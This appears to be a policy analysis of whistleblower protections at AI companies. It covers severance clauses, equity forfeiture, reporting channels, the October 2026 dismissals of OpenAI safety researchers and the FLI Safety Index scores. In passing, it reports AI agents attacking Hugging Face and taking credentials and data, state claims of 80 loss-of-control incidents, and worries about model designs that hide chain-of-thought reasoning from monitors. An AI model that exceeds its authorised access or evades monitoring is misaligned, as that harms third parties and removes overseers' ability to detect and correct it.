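
simeon_c had proposed that AI safety funders compensate Kokotajlo, partly to encourage others to refuse. Another commenter thought the money would do more good in a lawsuit, because the threat would probably fail in court and a ruling would reassure every former employee at once. The lawsuit was the better idea, since compensation only influences people who know they can expect it. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of the first report, however, so the episode left no such ruling for employees of other companies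 to rely on.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses but did not threaten anyone's vested equity. In mid-2024, the company said it had included the clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It concluded that this practice conflicted with its mission and began removing the clauses on 1 June 2024, shortly after the OpenAI scandal. It also promised not to enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

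Some of these clauses were confidential. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, would not claim that the company had never offered a confidential one, but he said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic would still honour its obligations under mutual agreements, an exception OpenAI had also made.

Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had accepted cash to sign a clause he had to keep secret. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take away, and he described no improper treatment. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning the money down. Anthropic released him from the clause and the duty to hide it when he asked in 2024.

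A secret non-disparagement agreement can mislead the public even when the employee was fairly compensated for signing it. If a respected researcher leaves a company and never criticises it, outsiders may take her silence as approval, and they can't correct that impression if she isn't allowed to disclose the agreement.

Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement terms on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from "publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic". It also promises that any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not prevent them from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

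This promise is substantial, but Anthropic can still pay people not to criticise it on subjects other than safety, and the boundary between those subjects and safety may be unclear. Suppose a former employee says that executives misled investors about how reliable a safeguard was. She could call this a safety concern, while the company could call it criticism of its finances. The company also promises only that she may reveal that the clause exists, not its wording or how much she was paid to accept it. Someone negotiating a severance agreement could ask for a sentence stating that she alone decides, in good faith, what counts as a safety concern.

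### Which promises protect equity

A company can damage someone's equity in several ways, and a promise not to use one of them may still allow the others. It can cancel vested shares, which are pay already earned. It can end future vesting, which happens automatically on dismissal. It can also leave vested shares in place but refuse the holder a chance to sell them.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) does not name equity among its examples of retaliation, but cancelling a current employee's shares because she raised a concern would plainly count as an "adverse action". The policy may no longer protect her, however, if the company excludes her from a tender offer long after she has left. OpenAI could close this gap by naming vested equity and tender offers in its definition of retaliation and applying that definition to former employees.

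Anthropic's policy on RSP breaches forbids "hindering any earned benefits", which covers more than cancelling them. An employee excluded from a tender offer could argue that the company had hindered a benefit she had earned. The company might reply that she had earned the shares but not an invitation to sell them. Unvested shares are not yet earned, so an employee dismissed before they vest would have to rely on the general ban on retaliation to challenge the dismissal.

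| Promise | Cancelling vested equity | Ending future vesting by dismissal | Refusing a chance to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principle of the June 2024 open letter | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered, as "hindering" |
| OpenAI's statements of May 2024 | Covered, whatever the reason | Not covered | Expectation only |
| OpenAI's 2026 policy | Covered if done because of a report | Covered if the dismissal is retaliation | Covered for current staff, unclear after they leave |
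| Anthropic's policy on RSP breaches | Covered | Covered if the dismissal is retaliation | Arguably covered |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | Only under the general promise to protect reporters | Only under the general promise | Only under the general promise |

OpenAI conceded much of the open letter's first principle twelve days before the letter appeared. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork, which went further than the principle in one respect, because the principle covers only criticism about risk. But the change does not address individually negotiated agreements, and the principle, unlike OpenAI, makes no exception for mutual clauses.

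Anthropic's non-disparagement pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) comes close to the letter's request, and goes beyond it by letting people reveal that a non-disparagement clause exists. Anthropic's published promise on equity is narrower than the letter's request. The letter would protect the shares of people who criticise the company publicly, while Anthropic's policy on RSP breaches protects people who report a breach. A former employee who publicly criticised the RSP as too weak could rely on the non-disparagement pledge, but that pledge doesn't mention equity.

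Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, so their employees can normally sell vested shares through a broker without waiting for a tender offer. Dismissal still ends their vesting, and a severance agreement may restrict what they say. Before signing one, an employee of these companies or of xAI should get written answers on whether it contains a non-disparagement clause, whether safety concerns are exempt, and whether she may tell anyone about it.

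### A hypothetical dismissal with $3.5 million at stake

Suppose an employee of a private AI company in California has $2 million in vested shares and another $1.5 million that will vest in equal monthly installments over three years. The company dismisses her for reporting that it skipped a required safety test. The figures in this example are invented, and the share price is held constant at first.

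Under an ordinary vesting schedule, an employee who leaves with $2 million in vested shares and $1.5 million in unvested shares keeps the vested shares and loses all the unvested ones. She loses $500,000 for each year she would have stayed, or about $41,700 a month. She also can't sell her vested shares to cover living expenses until the company holds a tender offer or goes public.

Dismissing her for the report would break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI warns that people who retaliate may face discipline, up to dismissal, but it does not promise to reinstate her or restore her shares. It could therefore dismiss the manager too without making up her $1.5 million loss. Anthropic promises corrective action when it substantiates a report of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it accepted that retaliation also breached that policy, it could restore her vesting, but it would decide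 what was "appropriate and proportional".

If a statute protected her report, a court could restore some of the money, most quickly through an injunction. Suppose she is a covered employee under SB 53 and, after two months, a judge orders the company to reinstate her with her old vesting schedule. She would have missed about $83,000 of vesting, which she could try to recover separately.

If she has to wait for a final judgment, the calculation is less favourable. Suppose she wins damages 18 months after her dismissal, having meanwhile found a job that gives her $20,000 of equity a month:

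| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares that would have vested before the judgment | $750,000 |
| Less equity from the new job | −$360,000 |
| Loss up to the judgment | $390,000 |
| Shares that would have vested after the judgment | $750,000 |

She has a reasonable claim to the $390,000 if the court treats lost equity as part of her pay, but the law on unvested shares is unsettled. The later $750,000 is harder to win because a court would have to reinstate her or compensate her for future earnings, and the company could argue that she would have left anyway or that it would later have dismissed her for a lawful reason. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would double back pay, which could raise the $390,000 to $780,000 if back pay includes equity. The $10,000 maximum penalty under California's general whistleblower statute would replace about a week of vesting.

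A dismissed employee probably could not claim her unvested shares as unpaid wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his restricted stock vested had not earned it, so the company owed him no wages for it. She would have to prove that her dismissal was unlawful and claim the shares as damages.

If the company also cancelled her $2 million in vested shares, she would have a stronger case, because the agreement that granted them is a contract, unlike most whistleblower policies. The California Supreme Court also suggested in *Guz v. Bechtel National* that an employer may act unlawfully if it dismisses someone as a pretext to cheat her of pay she has already earned. But if the agreement has a clause like the one in OpenAI's 2023 documents, which lets the company cancel a dismissed employee's shares, she has to persuade the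 court to limit or strike down that power.

Refusing to let her sell could cost her as much as cancelling shares. Suppose the company leaves her out of a tender offer six months after her dismissal, and the share price halves before the next chance to sell. Her vested stake falls from $2 million to $1 million, although she still owns every share. To compensate her, a court would have to decide that the company owed her a place in the offer and then estimate how many shares she would have sold. If the price had doubled instead, she would have gained by waiting and might have no loss to claim.

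Her case may never reach court, because the company may offer her severance, say $150,000, in return for a release of claims. If she has a 40% chance of winning $390,000, her claim is worth about $156,000 on average before legal costs, so she could sensibly accept. The company would then have settled a strong allegation of retaliation for less than four months of her vesting. Before signing, she should ask a lawyer which claims the release covers and whether she could still speak about the missing test.

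### Why companies want forfeiture and repurchase terms

Companies have good reasons for most of these terms. Vesting rewards people for staying, and few would stay as long if they received four years of shares on their first day. An employee who resigns halfway through has done half the work, so it is fair for the company to keep the unvested shares. This reasoning fails when the company fires her to punish her for a report.

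Private companies also want to control who owns them. If former staff could sell to anyone, a competitor might buy a stake and gain access to information the company must give shareholders. A right to repurchase an employee's shares when she leaves prevents this. If the company pays the current market value, she keeps her past pay and loses only future gains, but a nominal price in effect cancels the shares.

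Forfeiture for serious misconduct is also defensible. An engineer who sells a model's weights to a foreign government should not keep shares whose value they have damaged. But companies often define misconduct broadly, so a whistleblower who copies a test result as evidence could lose their shares too. A company could avoid this by limiting forfeiture to proven theft, fraud or similar acts, and by stating that a protected disclosure never counts as misconduct.

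Tender offers need limits because buyers bring a fixed amount of money. If staff want to sell $10 billion of shares and buyers want only $6 billion, some sales have to wait. The company can apply the same cap to everyone or give priority to current staff, whom it wants to keep. Either rule is legitimate if the company announces it in advance. Complete discretion over who may sell is much harder to justify, because the company can stop a critic from selling without giving a reason.

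Releases and non-disparagement clauses give a company some certainty that a dispute is over. This matters because a former employee can accuse the company in public while privacy rules or the risk of a lawsuit keep it from giving its side. That is a fair reason to offer extra money for a settlement, but it does not justify making people sign to keep pay they have already earned. A company can also settle an employment dispute without restricting what the employee says about the safety of its models.

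## What staff may say outside the company

When an employee takes a concern outside the company, her protection depends on whether she tells a government authority, a legislator, an independent safety organisation or the press. OpenAI promises not to punish good-faith reports to public authorities, including Congress, but treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders as misconduct. In its published policy, Anthropic protects reports to government authorities about potential violations of law and asks the people who make them to avoid disclosing confidential information unnecessarily.

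| Audience | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government authorities | Protected if in good faith, with no notice to the company | Protected for potential violations of law |
| Legislators | Protected on the same terms | Unclear whether they count as government authorities |
| Independent safety organisations | Only with the company's permission | Staff may share most information with METR |
| Press and public | Leaks are misconduct; no ban on criticism that reveals nothing confidential | Safety criticism allowed, but confidentiality still applies |

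### Government authorities

OpenAI tells staff that "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority". These authorities include the SEC, the federal agencies that enforce labour and anti-discrimination law, and any other public body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. The company also refers staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for violations of law and "potentially catastrophic safety issues". OpenAI's promise therefore covers a product engineer who calls the hotline about a lawful launch he fears is dangerous, even if SB 53 doesn't cover his job.

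Some of the best AI experts in government work for bodies that OpenAI's promise may not cover. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models but enforces no laws, so a researcher who takes an alarming result there can't be sure the promise protects her. OpenAI's list gives only examples, so she has some room to argue that the promise applies.

Anthropic's protection for external reports is narrower because it covers only potential violations of law. An employee who tells an authority about a danger that breaks no law may have to rely on SB 53 instead. Anthropic also asks employees to avoid unnecessary disclosure, which is reasonable because an employee can usually report a missing test without explaining how the model works. But the employee has to decide what is necessary before she reports, and the company may later disagree.

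A right to report also doesn't include a right to take documents. OpenAI classes taking its documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law". The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers or research charities.

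An employee can often avoid copying a document by describing it to the authority, which can then demand it. According to Nolan, in the week of the October dismissals California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents. Telling an investigator which log to ask for may help more than copying a hundred files, and it is less risky.

### The 2024 complaint to the SEC

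OpenAI's assurance that staff need not notify it first responds to a complaint whistleblowers made to the SEC in July 2024. They said OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements illegally restricted what staff could tell federal authorities, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). The wording of the contracts alone could violate the SEC's rule.

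The first visible result came on 22 July, when five senators led by Brian Schatz demanded information about OpenAI's safety commitments, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reported. OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a reporting channel, and the senators asked in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company did the same. Senator Chuck Grassley then sent his own letter, and OpenAI published its first whistleblower policy in October.

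It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the complaint, since the agency normally keeps its investigations confidential. OpenAI's current policy addresses the substance of the accusation, but it doesn't change the contracts employees have signed. An employee should therefore check that her confidentiality agreement contains the same exception for reports to authorities. If it doesn't, the agreement itself may be reportable to the SEC.

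### Legislators

OpenAI names Congress as an example of a legislative authority, so a state legislature should qualify too. The company's promise is clearer about Congress than SB 53, which protects reports to "a federal authority" without specifying whether that includes members of Congress.

This protection is valuable because legislators investigating an AI company depend on what the company tells them. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 with questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He complained in his *OpenAI follow up letter* that the company's reply left several questions unanswered, including what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took.

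Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats raised a more serious omission, which was that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned warnings from two of its employees. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that the two had told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the two employees had also told Congress, OpenAI's current policy would have protected them, and Casar could have asked about the warnings in his first letter.

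An employee who gives information to Congress can't control who else learns it. A member can read her account aloud at a hearing, and the company may be able to work out that it came from her.

### The press and the public

OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, under the heading of confidential information. The rule does not forbid staff to express an opinion. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 signatories from OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Two years earlier, only four people then working at OpenAI signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously.

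An employee can sign such a petition, or say "we are moving too fast", without revealing anything confidential. The public would learn more from a specific accusation, such as "we skipped the biological-weapons test", but that is probably confidential. Anthropic has pledged not to use non-disparagement terms to silence public safety concerns, but the pledge doesn't release staff from their duty of confidentiality.

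Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that more staff should object loudly, and sometimes resign and speak in public. He thinks this works because companies fear their own staff will come to see them as the villains, and because events may move too fast for legislation. This is a good argument for public criticism, but staff can criticize a company without leaking. A company that fears losing its staff has reason to worry about the petition's 394 signatures even if the petition reveals nothing confidential.

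OpenAI's appendix says the law may protect public disclosure by staff in the EU in limited circumstances. It lists both the media and civil society organisations as examples of the public, so a researcher in Dublin who confides in a safety charity would have to meet the same conditions as one who calls a newspaper.

### Independent safety organisations

Organisations such as METR and Redwood Research employ people who can understand a technical safety problem. They are neither regulators nor newspapers, and they often work with AI companies under confidentiality agreements. Many safety researchers talk to them as part of their jobs. OpenAI's policy allows these conversations if the company has authorised them, but it doesn't explain who can give permission or what form it should take.

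Anthropic announced clearer terms in October 2026, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as "model architectures" (the internal designs of its models). Three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over whom staff may talk to and what they may share.

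### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked at OpenAI on keeping a model's chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the notes a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem, and reading them is one way to catch a misbehaving model. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Hindustan Times reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed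 with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the logs, and Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

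On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear.

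A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They denied being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end those partnerships.

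OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment.

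### What the two sides dispute

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they share confidential information outside the company? | No, never | They violated policies on sensitive information more than once |
| Did they have permission for their outside contacts? | Yes, the contacts were part of their jobs, and board members and executives knew of them | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
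| What part did Signal play? | Balesni and Korbak say leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
| What did Wang do wrong? | OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email; she says she opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For raising safety concerns or working with outside researchers | For mishandling sensitive information |

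OpenAI has not published what information it believes the three researchers mishandled. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason for discretion, but outsiders can't test its account. The researchers have denied in general terms that they shared anything confidential, but that doesn't show what their messages contained, and the company may define confidential information more broadly than they do. The best evidence for either side may have been lost when the messages disappeared.

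Wang's case is the most puzzling because there is no specific public explanation of what she did wrong. She says OpenAI gave her one reason for her dismissal, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox. OpenAI has since said that the access itself wasn't a problem.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. If he is right, that leak did not pass from the researchers through him, but their chats with him could still have broken OpenAI's rules.

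### How OpenAI's policy applies

Neither METR nor Redwood Research is an outside authority under OpenAI's policy, because neither one enforces laws or has a legal mandate to receive reports. So the policy's promise to protect external reporting doesn't cover what the three told Greenblatt, even if they acted in good faith. Whether OpenAI broke its policy depends on what they shared, what permission they had, and why the company dismissed them.

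Balesni said he removed company secrets from his proposal before he shared it, and the letter makes the same point about his work with other companies, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But a proposal that companies not build a certain kind of model might suggest that one of them is considering it, so honest readers could disagree about whether the edited document revealed any secrets.

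Permission to talk to someone can also be limited to certain topics. Greenblatt was both a METR contractor with access to OpenAI's logs and an outside researcher campaigning against certain model designs. Korbak might have been allowed to discuss the logs with him but not OpenAI's plans for its next model. Balesni's permission to discuss the proposal might not have covered related technical details.

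OpenAI's policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, so Korbak and Balesni could have broken a rule by using Signal for work even if they revealed nothing. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That doesn't make them permitted, but if OpenAI tolerated Signal among other staff and punished only these researchers for using it, the rule would look like a pretext.

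The researchers also raised their concerns inside the company, and the policy treats those discussions differently. A warning that new designs will make models harder to monitor is an AI Safety Concern, and OpenAI encourages staff to discuss such concerns with colleagues and leaders. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni for doing so, that was retaliation, even if he had also used an unapproved app, but the policy allowed it to dismiss him for mishandling information. Here too, the employer's motive is difficult to prove.

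The law also distinguishes between concerns raised internally and disclosures to outsiders. Before the researchers had spoken publicly, Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation. He was probably right, but the researchers later claimed that OpenAI had punished them for concerns they raised internally. SB 53 might protect them for raising those concerns if their jobs and the dangers they described fit its definitions.

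Leopold Aschenbrenner described showing a document to outside researchers as normal practice at OpenAI. An unwritten custom is poor protection because it depends on colleagues and managers confirming it later, when they may have reason not to. Before discussing sensitive work with an outside expert, an employee should get written permission that names the person, the subject and the app or system they will use.

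### The responses, and what has happened since

Casar reacted within days, writing that "this looks like they're firing whistleblowers". In their letter of 29 October, the 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly.

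The lawmakers were premature in calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" before they had those answers. But they asked the right questions, because the answers would show whether the researchers had broken a rule and whether OpenAI had enforced it consistently. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If that includes sharing it with private organisations, they were asking for more protection than OpenAI's policy or any American statute now offers.

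Koch and his co-authors accused OpenAI of contradicting itself. On 29 September, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The accusation is fair if Korbak's account is right, since OpenAI had chosen METR as an evaluator and he was its contact. It is weaker if the three shared more than OpenAI had authorised, because a company can promise to open its records to auditors without letting each employee choose what to show them.

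Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let them assess its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access includes discussions with OpenAI's researchers and engineers, so more staff now have an authorised way to talk to outside experts.

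In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements' terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access an employee has. He quotes terms from Apollo under which it can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions.

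These terms are a sensible compromise for an assessment, but a whistleblower would also need to know whether she may approach Apollo on her own initiative, and whether OpenAI would protect her if she told Apollo something management wanted to keep internal.

California also sued OpenAI in November, over what the state's Attorney General described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. He blamed a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety. The case could bring internal records into court, but it concerns the behaviour of AI agents, so it may never establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. As of early December 2026, the public did not know what information the three had allegedly mishandled.

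### The case for protecting disclosure to independent experts

The second principle of the Right to Warn letter would let staff report concerns to independent experts, and the fourth would protect staff who go public as a last resort. These carry different risks because an expert organisation can promise to keep information confidential, while a public disclosure can't be undone.

The simplest argument for the second principle is that experts can tell whether a concern is serious. If Balesni had taken his worry about new model designs to the Attorney General's hotline, somebody there would first have had to learn what a chain of thought is and why it matters that a model writes less of it down, which METR's staff already know. An authority can hire its own experts, but a launch may go ahead before it does.

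Evaluators also need help from insiders to know what to ask for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI opened its records to METR and Redwood Research for six days. An employee who can tell evaluators "you haven't seen the logs from the second cluster" is very useful when time is so short. If she needs the company's permission to say it, the company controls both the evidence and whether she can tell evaluators that some of it is missing.

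The dismissals may also have discouraged contact with outsiders that everybody agrees is useful. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and was repeating what others had told him, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. But fear is a plausible reaction when a company dismisses three people for breaking rules on sensitive information and doesn't explain publicly what they did. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, clear written rules would help other staff avoid the same mistake.

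The case for the fourth principle is weaker, though it is strongest when a danger is imminent and both the company and the authorities have ignored it. The EU directive already protects some public disclosures of this kind. But if an employee wrongly concluded that other processes had failed, the confidential information would be public before anyone could correct the mistake.

### The case for secrecy

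AI companies face real security threats, so they have good reason to investigate leaks and to care which apps their researchers use. On 13 October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, citing NDTV, reports that staff with access to the source code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work.

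The same report also shows why companies need to protect people who speak up. Employees had warned management and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some came to think that leaders cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. Secrecy keeps model designs from spies, but it can also hide a company's poor security.

Secrecy can serve safety more directly when the secret itself is dangerous. After The Information's article on Astra, Pachocki worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If rivals learn that a less readable design makes models more capable, they may copy it, so a researcher who reveals the design to stop it could help spread it. This is a better argument for secrecy than commercial advantage because it should persuade someone who cares only about safety.

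This argument is weaker against a confidential report to one organisation than against a newspaper story. Still, each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, and people in this field change jobs often. Greenblatt, for example, moved from Redwood Research to METR within months of the Hugging Face investigation. Companies would also want to know which organisations count as independent experts, since almost anyone could set up a safety charity. This may be one reason Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures.

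OpenAI's research leaders also argued that they could not do their work without a high degree of trust. If executives think any researcher might send a plan to an outside friend, they will show plans to fewer researchers, and fewer people will be able to notice a danger. This is a sound argument for rules about sharing, but the rules have to be clear, because employees also need to trust that the company won't punish them for contacts it had encouraged.

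A company could meet most of these objections by naming the organisations its staff may approach, binding them to confidentiality and providing a secure channel. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has some of these features, but it excludes model architectures, which were the subject of the fear that led to the October dispute. An Anthropic researcher who shared Balesni's worry could tell METR that she was concerned about monitoring, but might not be allowed to describe the design behind her concern.

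The exclusion makes sense for most conversations, since METR rarely needs to know how a model is built. For the rest, a company could clear one or two people at METR to hear about restricted subjects under the same security rules as its own senior staff. Those people could then judge whether a model's design was dangerous and report their conclusion to the board without publishing how the model works.

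## How outsiders rate the policies and what the figures show

Two non-profits assess the AI companies' whistleblower policies. The Future of Life Institute scores the policies' quality in its AI Safety Index, and AIWI grades the companies on how much of their policies they make public. Both rely mainly on what the companies write and claim, because the companies publish almost nothing about how many people report or what happens to them afterwards.

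### How the Safety Index scores a policy

The institute publishes its index twice a year. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the late-2025 edition on 2 December, and the next followed in July 2026. The institute scores whistleblower policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, in five sections: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. It took the general items from ISO 37002 (the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU whistleblower directive.

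A company scores 0 on any item for which the institute finds no information. A low score can therefore mean that the company offers little protection or that it has disclosed little.

| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 | Main evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy on RSP breaches |
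| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from late 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | Not assessed | 0.5 | Statement that a policy exists |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | None |

The order of the top three means little. The overall score is the average of the five section averages, so an item counts for more in a section with fewer items. If all 29 items counted equally, OpenAI would have led in late 2025 with 5.2, ahead of Google with 5.1 and Anthropic with 5.0. In July 2026, all three would have scored between 5.8 and 5.9.

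The July 2026 results also seem to contain an error. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 10 on each of the four AI safety items but 9 for the whole section. If the four item scores are right, Google's overall score should be about 5.8, which would put it ahead of Anthropic.

### How an unpublished policy can score as well as a published one

Google has kept its whistleblower policy private, but this has lowered its index score very little. Public access to the policy is one of eight items in one of the index's five sections, so it is worth at most a quarter of a point overall. Google scored 2 out of 10 on this item in both editions, and full marks would have added 0.2 points to its total.

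A company that publishes its policy can even lose points, because outsiders can then check its claims. These are some of the scores from late 2025 and July 2026:

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the policy | 0, then 10 | 10, then 10 | 2, then 2 |
| Range of people protected | 10, then 9 | 3, then 7 | 10, then 10 |
| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 10, then 0 | 10, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
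| Anonymous two-way contact | 10, then 10 | 10, then 0 | 10, then 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 7, then 0 | 5, then 10 | 10, then 10 |

In its late-2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators or accredited journalists, when internal channels had failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all chose the strongest answer and scored 10 for disclosure to the media. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies, which is a much narrower promise.

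By July 2026, the institute could read Anthropic's newly published policy and OpenAI's longer one, and it cut Anthropic's score to 0 and OpenAI's to 5. Google's score stayed at 10. Nobody outside Google can check whether the company would protect an employee who spoke to a journalist.

Meta more than doubled its score between the two editions, largely by answering the survey. Its score for the range of people protected rose from 2 to 10, and its average on the AI safety items from 0 to 7.5. It may also have improved its rules, but its policy is still private.

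Meta also told the institute that it was developing a protocol for reports of catastrophic danger or of noncompliance with its safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would reach an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta full marks for protecting reports about its safety framework while this protocol was unfinished. Meta's existing policy may already cover such reports, but outsiders can't confirm that either.

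The institute did not accept every survey answer. In late 2025, it gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports and 2 for feedback, although Google claimed to meet the deadlines. It is unclear why the institute accepted what Google said about journalists but not what it said about deadlines.

Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the published policies. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way contact fell to 0, although its investigators can still question anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. OpenAI scored 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one in the same policy. Anthropic scored 0 on that item, although under its RSP, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member.

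The criteria on which every company scored zero are more informative. In both editions, no company scored a point for monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation, having an outsider certify its system, or measuring how well the system works. Some companies may do these things without disclosing them, but they would have an obvious reason to tell the institute.

### Policy scores and track records

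The institute separately collects evidence on how each company treats its critics. A panel of outside experts weighs this evidence alongside the policy scores and the company's legal structure, then gives the company a letter grade for governance and accountability. In July 2026, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

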